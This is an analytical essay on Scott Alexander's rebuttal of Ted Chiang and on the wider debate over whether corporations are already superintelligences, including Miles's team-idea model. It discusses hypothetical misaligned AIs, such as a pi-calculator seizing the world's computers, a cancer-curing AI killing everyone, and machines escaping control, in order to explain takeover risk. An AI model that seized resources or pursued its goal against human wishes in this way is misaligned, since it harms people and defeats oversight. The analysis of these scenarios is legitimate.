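# Scott Alexander's rebuttal of the claim that corporations are already superintelligences

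## Who says that corporations are already a kind of AI, and what do they conclude?

*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* is an essay that the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog Slate Star Codex on 15 January 2018. Alexander was replying to the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who had pointed out four weeks earlier that the artificial intelligence (AI) that technologists fear closely resembles the companies they run. Chiang concluded that the fear does not reflect a real threat. Alexander agrees about the resemblance but disagrees with that conclusion.

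Their dispute is part of a longer one about the slogan that corporations are already superintelligences. Writers have made versions of this claim since at least 2010. They agree on the comparison much more than on what follows from it. Some use it to dismiss the danger from AI, and others use it to explain that danger.

A *superintelligence* is a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. A program that beats every human at the board game Go but can do nothing else does not qualify. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ*, which his essay refers readers to, gives one reason to think that such a mind could soon follow a human-level one. Evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. The gap between an average person and Einstein is ordinary variation in the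 same kind of brain. On a scale that puts rats at 30 and chimpanzees at 60, the average human might be at 98 and Einstein at 100. A machine that improved steadily on this scale would spend very little time in the human range.

*Alignment* is the match between what a system pursues and what people want from it. The usual example of misalignment is the *paperclip maximizer*, an imagined AI that pursues one trivial goal, making paperclips, and destroys everything else people value. It acts without malice and keeps going because nothing in its goal gives it a reason to stop. Alexander classes both this AI and the profit-seeking firm as *optimization processes*, meaning anything that steers outcomes towards a target, whether or not it is conscious. Evolution is another, with reproductive fitness as its target.

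### Ted Chiang's essay

BuzzFeed published Chiang's *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* on 18 December 2017, as one of several pieces about the forces that had shaped the year. It first ran under a blunter title, *The Real Danger To Civilization Isn't AI: It's Runaway Capitalism*, which Alexander uses in his rebuttal.

Chiang starts from an example of Elon Musk's, which is a version of the paperclip maximizer. Musk, who had told a meeting of US governors that summer that AI endangers human civilization, imagined an AI with the job of picking strawberries. The AI redesigns itself to pick more of them and eventually destroys civilization so that it can cover all of the Earth's surface with strawberry fields.

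Chiang writes that most people find the scenario absurd, but that a surprising number of technologists take it seriously because they already work among companies that behave this way. Every startup, he says, wants to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. Chiang also complains that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could be almost anything, such as a benevolent genie or a mathematician working on theorems too abstract for humans to follow. He thinks Silicon Valley's choice to picture it as a ruthless monopolist is evidence about Silicon Valley.

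The essay's main argument is about *insight*. Psychologists use the word for a patient's awareness of their own illness. Chiang widens it to the ability to recognize patterns in one's own behaviour, and he proposes it as the best test of whether an AI has reached human-level cognition. The AIs in doomsday stories fail this test because they can solve problems no human could, but never step back and ask whether their present course is a good idea, as almost every adult has done. Chiang used to find this odd, until he noticed that corporations are machines with the same defect. The people who run a company presumably have insight, but capitalism does not reward them for using it, and leads them to replace their own judgement of what is good with whatever the market decides.

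This argument may support the opposite conclusion. Companies get a great deal done, and if one can pursue a target competently for decades, on a large scale, without anyone in it stepping back to question that target, then competence does not guarantee insight. The strawberry picker's lack of insight would then not make it implausible. Chiang does not address this.

Chiang adds a second resemblance, the lack of outside control. People who forecast dangerous AI assume that nobody will be able to switch it off. He says the technology industry has treated the internet as beyond the reach of government since 1996, when John Perry Barlow published a manifesto saying so. Chiang therefore finds it ironic that people in the industry propose to give AIs goals that match human goals, since society never did this for Facebook and Amazon. He suspects that designing a friendly AI is simply more fun than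 regulating an industry.

Chiang considers whether the warnings are a deliberate distraction and rejects the idea, because Mark Zuckerberg should then have been issuing the loudest ones, and Zuckerberg was complacent about AI. He grants that the fears are probably genuine, but thinks they reflect technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. He says little about the technology itself. AlphaGo Zero, the program from Google's DeepMind that became the world's best Go player in days by playing against itself, did not worry him, since its techniques were of no use for physical tasks and a robot that could scramble eggs in a stranger's kitchen was still a long way off. That judgement is about the machines of 2017 and has little bearing on later ones. Chiang sees the pressing danger as the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, which escape antitrust scrutiny because they do not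 raise prices for consumers. He wants companies to recognize the consequences of what they do, and he says explicitly that this does not require abandoning capitalism.

Nowhere in the essay does Chiang call a corporation superintelligent. His corporations are machines that lack something most adults have.

### Writers who come closer to the slogan

The statistician Cosma Shalizi came fairly close to the claim that corporations are already a kind of AI in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010). The Singularity is the predicted moment when machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee. Shalizi says, half-jokingly, that it was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. It left behind vast, inhuman systems for processing information, namely the market and the modern bureaucracy, public or private, with an "implacable drive" to draw more of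 the world into themselves. He doesn't present these systems as superintelligent, and says they are not even intelligent in the way people experience intelligence.

Sebastian Benthall went further in *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* (2012), a post on LessWrong, a forum where people had long debated the risk from AI. He argues that an organization, in which he includes the computers as well as the people, is intelligent because economists can model it as having preferences and because it has a lot of power to satisfy them. It can also improve itself by hiring analysts, buying computing power and paying for AI research, and self-improvement is supposed to be how a clever machine becomes an overwhelmingly powerful one.

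Benthall had put the idea to Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and he quotes Muehlhauser's objection. Muehlhauser defined super-human intelligence as an agent at least as good as humans at just about every skill they use to reach their goals. He said that no organization meets this definition, and that organizations consist of people, whose brains have to fit inside skulls, whereas an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall replied that organizations own warehouses of computers too, and that we should judge an intelligence only on the skills its own goals require, so an oil company need not compose music. The reply is fair up to a point, but it sets a much lower standard, by which the Go program is as intelligent as anything could be.

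Tim Maly used nearly the same slogan as the title of a short blog post, *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* (2013). He had been reading about an imagined AI that wants people to press a button whenever it answers correctly. It behaves well until it is strong enough to kill everyone and press the button itself, very fast. Its goal was close to helping people, but not the same. Maly suggests that profit is a similar goal. In his account, firms long made money by inventing things and improving customers' lives, then became powerful enough to reshape the world around them instead. He presents this as a "what if", says he wrote it hastily, and adds many caveats. He gives no evidence for the turning point, the part of the story that most needs it.

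Danny Hillis, a computer scientist and inventor, makes the fullest case that organizations have goals of their own. In a discussion that the website Edge published as *Emergences* (2019), he described corporations and nation states as early intelligences, much more powerful than individuals in some respects and much weaker in others. People build them to serve founders, shareholders, employees or customers, but they end up serving none of these groups exactly, and none of the groups controls them. Hillis derives this lack of control from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, by which a controller needs at least as many possible states as the thing it controls, and one person has far fewer than Google.

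Hillis thinks computers have made matters worse. Employees could once ignore a stupid or unkind company policy, but now the policy is built into software they cannot override. In the same discussion, the roboticist Rodney Brooks raised the East India Company, which grew enormous without computers. Hillis answered that it was less cohesive than a modern firm. Brooks later added that the company had an information technology of sorts, in clerks schooled so that any one of them could replace another. Hillis calls corporations "superintelligences", but he also says they may be very dumb in some ways, and a mind like that would not meet the definition above.

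About nine days after Chiang's essay, Charles Stross, another science fiction writer, called corporations "slow AI" in his keynote to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference in Leipzig. Stross (2017) dated the invention of AI to between 1553 and 1844, the year Britain let anyone register a company for a fee. He argues that corporations are artificial, are legally persons, and are made up of people they can replace much as a body replaces its cells. He borrows the concept of *instrumental convergence* from the literature on AI risk, the tendency of agents with quite different final goals to seek the same means. One firm sells beer and another sells life insurance, but both have to pursue money, because a firm without revenue goes bankrupt or is taken over by a bigger one. Stross calls this their common paperclip-maximizer goal. He applies the idea to Musk, who worries about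 AI software while running two maximizers of his own, Tesla for batteries and SpaceX for payloads in orbit.

Stross acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because a paperclip maximizer has one goal, while a company pursues its stated business, profit, growth and the wishes of whoever is currently in charge.

People still make the claim, now without irony. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research told an audience at Harvard in November 2025 that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years, in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025), his reason was that all of these have capabilities that humans do not have on their own. That is true, but a rowing crew also has such capabilities, so it would count as superintelligent by the same standard.

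### What they conclude

The most common conclusion is Chiang's, that corporations are the real danger and AI is a distraction from them. Maly likewise contrasts the AI we fear with the corporations we already face. Benthall reasons that if organizations are smarter than people and keep improving themselves, then anyone who worries about unfriendly minds should worry about "mean" organizations. He draws no further conclusion. The writer Cory Doctorow, who grouped himself with Chiang and Stross in Boing Boing (2017), thought that technology leaders were unknowingly projecting onto computers what they had reason to fear in their own businesses. On his later site, Pluralistic, Doctorow says that he and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who warns about AI, both worry about artificial lifeforms that have escaped human control, but that the ones he has in mind are limited liability companies,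 which already exist.

But the existence of one danger does not rule out another, and Chiang has since given reasons that depend less on the psychology of billionaires. In 2021 he argued in the New Yorker against the idea that programs could keep designing better versions of themselves without end. Kristian Olsen summarizes the case in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. Around the same time, Chiang described fears about technology as fears about how capitalism will use it. In an interview with Julien Crockett (2025), *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, he doubted that the "alignment problem" is anything new. He said that large corporations behave much worse than most of the people who work for them, and that no equation will fix that. We probably would not want ExxonMobil to have a highly capable AI that does exactly what its owner tells it,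 and ExxonMobil would not buy one that ignores its owner and does what is best for the world. This argument is better than the one from 2017 because it works even if the machines turn out to be very powerful, but for the same reason it no longer shows that fear of them is misplaced.

The political scientist Henry Farrell concludes instead that AI is one more system of a kind we already live with, and that a revolt of the machines is the wrong thing to fear. In *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) he builds on Shalizi's post and compares language models, markets, bureaucracies and even democracy to shoggoths, the shapeless slaves in H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction that revolted against their makers. Farrell writes that none of these systems is actually intelligent, and that machine learning will not rise up against us any more, or any less, than markets and bureaucracies already have. He still calls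 them monstrous in some respects, and he leaves open what language models will do. They might make bureaucracy even more complex and arbitrary, he writes, and their consequences for democracy could be dire. Farrell and Shalizi restated the position in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a "social technology", a systematic way of reorganizing relations among people, and consider it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They would rather have social scientists and computer scientists study how AI interacts with the older institutions.

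Much of their case rests on the absence of intentions, and that may not be enough. A paperclip maximizer only has to steer the world effectively towards its target, which doesn't require intentions in any rich sense. Shalizi's own picture of ceaselessly calculating systems with a drive to expand is close to that.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik gave a more optimistic reason for calm in her 2019 reply to Hillis. She said that people on average became healthier and safer as corporations and nation states rose, even though one might have expected these institutions to frustrate individual goals. Hillis agreed that humans are not powerless, but he thought the issue was the balance of power, which technology may be tipping towards corporations.

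Hillis wants to treat corporations as practice. He says we should work out how to build laws of robotics into companies instead of composing them for hypothetical machines, which ought to be easier and would be useful at once. Weyl also draws a design lesson from existing institutions. He argues that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people, because the systems lose the feedback that keeps them stable. One of his models is Kaizen, the Japanese practice of giving factory workers carefully chosen information about the whole production process so that they can improve their own step.

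Other writers use the comparison to support the fear of AI, as Hillis did in *I Think, Therefore AI* (2015). He argues that we designed governments and corporations to serve us, but we are imperfect designers and they developed goals of their own. He also says we could not feed seven billion people without them. He expects thinking machines to be "like that, only more so". He thinks they will be powerful enough to hurt us and will not always act in our interests, so he calls the design of machines that design smarter machines the most important design problem of all time.

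Stross reaches a similar conclusion, though he is more sceptical about AI. He told his audience in 2017 that he saw little evidence of self-directed AI arriving soon, and in a passage that *August 2026 AI links* (2026) reproduces, he still sees no reason to think language models are sentient. He worries that the law moves too slowly. Societies use regulation to restrain companies, and he credits it with seat belts and crumple zones. But it fails when the law arrives late or when an industry captures its regulator, which happens easily because the people who understand an industry mostly come from it. Stross says the European rule that made websites warn visitors about cookies would have been a good idea in 1993 or 1996, but it came in 2011, when sites had other ways to track people. Uber had been operating for eight years when the European Court of Justice ruled that it was a taxi service.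 Stross expects the law to do even worse against true AIs than it has against slow AI, because true AIs would change too fast for it to keep up.

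## What does Alexander's essay argue, and does it answer Chiang?

On Slate Star Codex, Alexander starts by calling Chiang's comparison a good point and generalizing it. He argues that companies and future superintelligences are both non-human optimization processes, so they will be similar in some ways. Politics is another such process, which optimizes for electability. Alexander warns against taking the comparison too far but doesn't list the differences.

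His example is Facebook, which "knows" that people enjoy meaningful offline relationships because it consists entirely of people who know this, but has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Alexander expects a superintelligence to be in much the same position, knowing everything people value but having no incentive to act on it. He spends only a few sentences on this, though this part of the essay bears most directly on Chiang's main argument.

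### Analogy and projection

Alexander reads Chiang as saying that the analogy between corporations and superintelligent AI proves fears of AI absurd, and he finds this a very strange use for an analogy. People call the Pentagon's budget a black hole, but while astronomers were still unsure whether black holes existed, nobody thought the budget had any bearing on the question. Alexander thinks Chiang's case is worse because a company and an AI share a real mechanism. Fusion power plants would also share a mechanism with stars, but he thinks it would be bizarre to conclude that stars are the real fusion plants and so the future will never contain fusion power.

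If anything, the inference should go the other way, since stars are good evidence that fusion releases energy. A commenter, eqdw, wrote that the comparison with capitalism first made him take the risk from AI seriously. Before that, the risk had seemed too remote to matter.

Much of the essay is about *projection*, which means attributing one's own traits to others without noticing. Chiang writes that Silicon Valley's capitalists have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image", though he doesn't use the word "projection". Alexander, a psychiatrist, says he is very reluctant to assume that a patient is projecting unless he knows the patient very well. He describes amateur therapists who hear a patient say "I think my husband hates our kids", decide that the patient unconsciously hates the children, and are then shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing the children. Their interpretation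 sounded plausible and gave them an excuse not to find out about the husband.

Alexander says that people can find resemblances of this kind between any two things, and he makes up several to prove it. In one, Einstein imagined super-stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists like him drew resources away from the humanities. In another, nuclear physicists became obsessed with chain reactions because Enrico Fermi's discoveries led to Leo Szilard's letter to Roosevelt, then to a bomb project and two destroyed cities. In a third, Watson and Crick came up with two intertwined molecules because they worked closely together. Black holes, chain reactions and the double helix are all real, regardless of what the people who described them were thinking.

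These parodies are a little unfair, because Alexander has just said that companies and AIs share a mechanism, while only a pun connects Einstein to a collapsed star. A reader called fuguenocht made roughly this complaint.

Another reader, blacktrance, suggested a better version of Chiang's charge without endorsing it: technologists are parochial. They have seen companies become more effective without becoming more reflective, so they assume that a far more capable AI will be an extreme case of the same thing. Someone who knew only horses, and had noticed that faster ones tend to be taller, might likewise expect people to travel at 100 miles an hour on horses the size of skyscrapers. This version at least identifies an error in reasoning, extrapolation from too narrow a sample, but it works only if technologists have no other grounds for their prediction.

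### Where the worry came from

Alexander also says the worry didn't start in Silicon Valley. He credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thinks was living in Chicago at the time. Leading AI scientists then publicized it, and the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did.

He is right about Silicon Valley, but the people he names came decades too late. A reader called Murphy pointed this out by quoting I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good considered a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence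 explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often leave out this proviso. Good was mainly hopeful in 1965, and his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, according to a biographical note that Barrat found among Good's papers.

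The idea is older still. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. It also dates Good's first account of the intelligence explosion to 1959, along with the point that such a machine would need human-friendly goals. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes Turing as saying that even if we could keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, we should feel greatly humbled as a species.

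Alexander may have meant the fully worked-out theory. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, describes most thought on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. Either way, the correction strengthens his argument. Turing and Good were British codebreakers who had never run a startup, and Good didn't move to the United States until 1967. The mistake about origins persists in Newport's *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, which describes self-improving AI as a trope that Silicon Valley futurists have been peddling since the 1960s.

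The idea that AI is dangerous came from outside Silicon Valley, but this weakens Chiang's argument less than Alexander thinks. Chiang asks why a surprising number of technologists believe it, and as fuguenocht pointed out, it could still have caught on in Silicon Valley because it suited the people there. But since the arguments were already in books, a simpler explanation is that some technologists read them and found them convincing.

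Chiang's explanation also fits some industry figures poorly. If running a ruthless technology company makes people afraid of AI, Mark Zuckerberg should have been afraid, but Chiang himself calls him complacent. The economist Joshua Gans pointed this out the day after Chiang's essay appeared, in a blog post titled *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong*. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes another industry figure, the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

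### Hollywood and global warming

Alexander ends his essay by comparing Chiang's argument to a hypothetical article about global warming. Many Hollywood celebrities speak out about global warming, and by January 2018 the public was learning that some of them worked among sexual harassers. Someone could therefore write "The Real Problem Isn't Global Warming, It's Hollywood Harassment", ignoring the science and explaining the whole worry as celebrities projecting their own moral failings. Alexander challenges readers to name any way this differs from what Chiang did. The only difference he admits is that we already believe global warming is real and dangerous.

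That difference matters more than he suggests, as a reconstruction of Chiang's argument makes clear:

1. Many technologists believe that a superintelligent AI would pursue its goal without restraint and destroy civilization.
2. They believe this because their own companies behave that way.
3. They would therefore believe it whether or not it was true.
4. Nobody has any other good reason to believe it.
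5. So we should not take the danger seriously.

This is a *debunking explanation*, an account of why people hold a belief, offered as a reason to doubt that belief. Such explanations are sometimes good. If I think it is raining only because a fortune-teller told me so, and I discover that she says this to everyone, I have lost my reason for thinking it. But if I can also see rain through the window, the discovery makes no difference. The argument therefore depends mostly on the fourth premise. The Hollywood article may be accurate about celebrities, but it fails because we have measurements and physics to support global warming.

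Even if we grant all four premises, the argument can only remove a reason to believe in the danger. The technologists' fear is evidence of danger to the extent that they would be more likely to feel it if the danger were real than if it weren't. If they would be equally likely to feel it in both cases, their fear should neither raise nor lower our estimate of the danger.

Yudkowsky made a similar point in an interview that a reader copied into the comments. Asked to respond to the charge that such ideas are escapist fantasy, he said that some people will be escapists whatever the truth about computer science is, so their existence is weak evidence. He said the important question is what happens when an AI improves itself. Suppose an improvement of size δ allows the AI to find another of size *k* × δ. If *k* stays above 1 for long enough, the improvements grow into an explosion. If *k* is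 below 1, they shrink, and at a constant *k* of one half they add up to only twice the first. The value of *k* depends on algorithms and can't be learned from information about billionaires.

Alexander's essay is effective against the second premise, and the Hollywood parallel shows that the first three are not enough without the fourth. But he says very little against the fourth. A reader who thinks there is solid evidence for global warming and none for dangerous AI can accept the whole parallel and still side with Chiang. In the comments, Ilya Shpitser raised the same problem with Alexander's other comparison, since physicists have a large body of evidence for black holes. Alexander's conclusion is modest, though. He says people should be disappointed by this way of handling possible catastrophes whether or not they believe in the risk from AI.

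One can also defend Chiang's priorities without any psychology. In the comments under the essay, a reader called Icedcoffee suggested that the hypothetical risks of AI should not outweigh the real harm that unrestrained capitalism is already doing. Alexander replied by asking whether somebody in 1990 should have ranked the hypothetical harms of global warming below the real harms of harassment in Hollywood. Icedcoffee conceded that his wording was misleading and restated the point as one about likelihood. Another reader, sty_silver, compared the expected harms using made-up numbers. If capitalism is certain to cause 1,000 units of damage and AI has a 10 percent chance of causing 100,000, the expected damage from AI is 10,000, which is ten times as much. In his reply to Alexander, Icedcoffee doubted this kind of calculation because, with very small probabilities and very large harms, people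 can adjust the numbers to get whatever risk they want. That is a fair worry, but the disagreement is now about how likely the danger is, as it should have been from the start.

### Did Alexander attack a straw man?

Several readers thought Alexander had missed the point. komponisto said Chiang is really arguing that capitalism is dangerous for the reasons technology billionaires think AI is dangerous. ChuckleberryFinn said that Chiang only plays down AI relative to capitalism and never claims that the analogy proves anything. Not A Random Name distrusted Alexander's method, saying that each part of the essay replaces Chiang's argument with a silly one and then refutes the replacement.

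Alexander is right that Chiang dismisses the danger. Chiang writes that the fears are probably genuine, but "That doesn't mean they reflect a real threat", and that we don't need to worry about Google's DeepMind. He still held this view in *Ted Chiang*, Perrigo's later profile for TIME. There he says that a computer that makes itself superintelligent is an interesting story idea, but that it is "just jarring" to hear people discuss it as something that will actually happen.

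Alexander is less accurate about how Chiang argues. Chiang mostly assumes that the strawberry scenario is absurd, as one reader, Mellow Irony, observed, and then uses the resemblance between companies and AI to explain why anyone believes it. He never says that this resemblance means AI must be harmless, so Alexander's fusion argument is a caricature. Alexander's criticism of the projection argument does apply to something Chiang wrote.

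Gans, another critic, also had trouble finding the argument. He wrote that he was lost and could not tell whether Chiang thought AI was a problem. He reasoned that anyone who wants to dismiss technologists' fear of AI as a generalization from their own companies should argue that the companies' power is an illusion. Chiang argues in the rest of the essay that this power is real and that nobody controls it, which makes the generalization look sensible.

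Gans also doubts that the companies are as single-minded as Chiang's argument requires. Chiang treats the lack of a paid, ad-free Facebook as proof that the company exists to show people ads. Gans thinks Facebook doesn't expect users to pay more than the ads bring in, and that the ads can't be annoying them very much, which to him suggests that the company has found a balance.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström sided with Alexander two days after the rebuttal appeared, in *Two excellent contemporary writers* (Haggstrom, 2018). He summarizes Chiang as arguing that capitalism exists and superintelligent AI doesn't, so only capitalism is a real danger. He calls this conclusion a non sequitur and says he has nothing to add to Alexander's "masterful exposition" of the errors. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a danger can lie in the future. But the argument Häggström rejects is not quite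 the one Alexander rejects, because Chiang left enough unsaid that careful readers can reconstruct his reasoning differently.

### The question about insight

In the first comment under the essay, a reader called Sniffnoy complained that Alexander hadn't answered Chiang on the object level, meaning that he hadn't explained why an AI would behave as people fear. Alexander replied, "If Chiang gets around to making an object level argument, I'll answer it." He also linked to his *Superintelligence FAQ* and recommended section 4.1.

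The joke is unfair, because Chiang makes at least two such arguments. One is that a superintelligence could just as well be a harmless mathematician. The FAQ discusses a very similar machine, whose only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as it can within a year. Its own computer could calculate a trillion. If it spent a month getting control of a supercomputer two hundred times faster, it could calculate far more, and more still with every computer in the world. So the harmless mathematician also has a reason to seize power, at least if its goal is open-ended. A machine that only had to find the first hundred digits would have much less reason to.

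Chiang also argues that a mind clever enough to destroy civilization should have the *insight* to step back and ask whether it is doing the right thing. In section 4.1, Alexander responds with the example of an AI whose only goal is to cure cancer. It finds that the quickest and surest method is to launch nuclear missiles and kill everyone. The AI is clever enough to know that people would hate this, but its goal was to cure cancer as effectively as possible, not to do what people would like. Alexander compares this with contraception. We understand that the urge to have sex evolved because it led to reproduction, but we use condoms anyway because we have the urge without having reproduction as our goal.

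Chiang writes that a superintelligent AI ought to realize that covering the planet in strawberry fields isn't in its own or anyone else's best interests. He is right that it would be bad for everyone else, but an AI that wants only strawberries would judge the plan by that goal, and it can think the plan over carefully and still conclude that it is excellent. A reader named Peter explained that people are different because they can use one desire to criticize another. He wants sugar, for example, but he also wants to be healthy. An AI with a single goal has no other desire to criticize it with, and even if it noticed that its goal was stupid, it would have no reason to mind.

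The Facebook example illustrates the same point on a smaller scale. Facebook's employees are capable of the insight Chiang asks for, but the company still doesn't act on what they know. Alexander links to section 4.1 there. So he does answer the insight argument, but he never tells readers that this is his answer. When he later quotes Chiang on insight, he discusses only bad therapists.

The FAQ dates from 2016, and part of its answer is outdated. Section 4.1 also says that computers do exactly what you tell them, with no common sense. One commenter objected that an AI with a human-level command of language should be able to handle context and nuance too, and today's language models usually can. Sty_silver replied that this wouldn't help if the AI's actual goal came from somewhere other than the instruction. The contraception example still holds for the same reason, since people understand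 evolution's "instruction" and use contraception anyway. It shows that a mind can understand what its maker was after without caring about it, a combination Chiang found very odd, though it doesn't show that anyone will build an AI with a dangerous goal.

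## How far do corporations fall short of superintelligence?

Other writers have described the differences between corporations and AI that Alexander left out. Two of the most detailed accounts are a video by Robert Miles, who makes films about AI alignment, and *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers the same subject. They broadly agree that a large company is far better than any individual at some kinds of thinking, but is no better than its best employee, or is worse, at others.

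### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom divides superintelligence into three kinds. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to his book, a *speed superintelligence* does what a human mind does but faster, so the outside world seems very slow to it. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at work they can split up and do at the same time. A *quality superintelligence* can do intellectual work that is beyond people in practice, even if it thinks no faster than they do.

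AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* explains that corporations come closest to collective superintelligence. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. But it lacks superhuman speed, because no number of employees will ever write an operating system in a minute. It also lacks superhuman quality of thought. Ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity where Einstein succeeded, though nobody can run the experiment.

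Strictly speaking, a company isn't a collective superintelligence either, because Bostrom reserves the term for systems that far outperform any present human group. This is partly a matter of definition, since a present company is itself one of those groups. Someone from 1700 might well have considered Boeing a collective superintelligence.

### Airliners and board games

Arbital's example of a company at its best is Boeing, whose finest airliner is probably far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone, because hundreds of people can work on different parts. Miles makes the same point about SpaceX, where one person can specialize in engines, another in aerodynamics and another in electronics. He says this gives the company superhuman breadth, since nobody could be so good at so many things, but each part is still the work of human specialists.

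A game of Go doesn't divide up like this, because the value of a stone in one corner depends on the rest of the board. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play Go in 2010, when programs were still weak. It could let its strongest employee play, but the others would add very little, and it would lose to the world champion. If it hired the world champion, it would play exactly as well as he did. Miles used the video game StarCraft as his example because people still beat computers at it. That is out of date, since DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players in 2019, but his point was about human teams, and several fairly good players who share control of one army will still lose to a single very good one.

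Both accounts mention a 1999 chess game between Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player, and "the World", a crowd that voted on each move over the internet. Kasparov won. The game is weaker evidence than it looks, because the crowd was mostly amateurs but lasted 62 moves, so it must have played much better than its typical member. Companies also don't have to make decisions by vote, but the fact remains that tens of thousands of people together did not outplay the best human.

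According to Arbital, corporate strategy is more like Go than like designing an airliner, so companies usually plan worse than their smartest employee, and often worse than their chief executive. When a company does something stupid, its share price often falls, which suggests that outsiders could see the mistake. A firm could collect its employees' knowledge through an internal prediction market, in which they bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time. Very few firms do this, and Arbital suggests the reason may be that the results embarrass overconfident managers. These markets only help with predictions that people can soon check, and nobody has an equally good method for combining many people's strategic judgement. Arbital gives no data on how often companies plan worse than their best people, though people who have worked in large companies will probably find the claim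 plausible.

### Why a company reacts slowly

A company can complete a lot of work in a given time (high *throughput*) while taking a long time to finish any single item (high *latency*). Miles compares this to sending a disk through the post instead of using a dial-up internet connection. The disk takes days to arrive, but it delivers so much data that its average rate can be higher.

Ten people can add up a thousand numbers much faster than one person, because each can take a hundred. They can't divide a simulation this way if every second depends on the one before, because whoever has the second hundred seconds must wait for the first hundred. Most work includes both kinds of task. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if *n* workers can share a fraction *p* of a job and the rest has to happen in sequence, they finish it 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*) times as fast as one worker. When they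 can share nine-tenths of the job, a thousand workers are about ten times as fast as one, and a million are hardly any faster than a thousand.

Adding people to a group doesn't reduce its latency. A group can react as quickly as its quickest member if that person can act alone, but a decision that has to pass through five people in turn takes at least the sum of their individual times. An AI on fast enough hardware could have both superhuman throughput and superhuman reaction times, a combination Miles says we have never seen in a general intelligence.

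Companies own machines that react faster than people, such as automated trading systems. Miles ignores companies' use of AI because including it would make the comparison circular. That was a sensible simplification, but each year it leaves out more of what companies do.

### A team that keeps its best idea

Some tasks don't divide up but still benefit from more people, because everyone can suggest an idea and the team can keep the best. Miles built a simple model to see how much this helps. He scored each person's idea at random from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on 100 and with a standard deviation of 20. Most ideas therefore land fairly close to 100, and a 70 or a 130 turns up now and then. Then he simulated teams of different sizes and looked at the best idea in each.

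| Team size | Expected best idea, standard deviation 20 | Miles's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 107 |
| 10 | 131 | not given |
| 100 | 150 | about 125 |
| 1,000 | 165 | about 135 |

The figures in Miles's video are too low for the standard deviation he states and would fit one between 10 and 12, but his conclusion is still right. The expected best of *n* ideas can exceed the mean by at most σ√(2 ln *n*), where σ is the standard deviation, and this limit grows slowly. A team of 10 would have to grow to 10,000 to double it. Miles leaves the case of seven billion people as an exercise for the viewer. With a standard deviation of 20, their best idea would score at most 235 on average.

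Alexander grants that a team of a thousand is superintelligent in a sense, because even its worst results are ideas that an individual would hardly ever have. But each is still an idea some human could have. A machine whose *average* idea scored 235 would ordinarily do at least as well as the whole human race at its best.

Real companies do worse than the model for two reasons, both of which Miles mentions. He assumes that people's ideas are independent, but colleagues with similar training tend to have the same ideas and miss the same ones. If half of the variation in quality is common to the whole team, the expected best of a thousand ideas falls from 165 to about 146, below what a hundred independent people would achieve. He also assumes that the team always recognizes its best idea. If managers choose the idea instead, and their ratings have a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality,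 their pick out of a thousand will score about 132 on average, roughly what ten people could manage with a perfect judge.

The model also understates what companies can do, because nobody in it improves anyone else's idea. A reader commenting on the AISafety.info article argues that clever enough organization might allow many ordinary minds to emulate a greater one. This is hard to rule out, since a brain is made of neurons that understand nothing. However, employees have to explain things to each other in words, and Arbital notes that an AI could instead put its extra computing power into one big brain with fast internal connections.

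There is also some evidence from real firms. The physicists Luis Bettencourt and Geoffrey West, who study how cities and companies grow, analyzed data on more than 23,000 publicly traded companies and found that profit per employee falls as the number of employees rises. A reader cited this against Benthall's claim that organizations are already more intelligent than people. Benthall replied that a company with diminishing returns can still be very good at reaching its goals, and that an AI might have diminishing returns too. He was right about both, and profit per employee is also a crude measure of thinking.

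### Ideas that nobody recognizes as good

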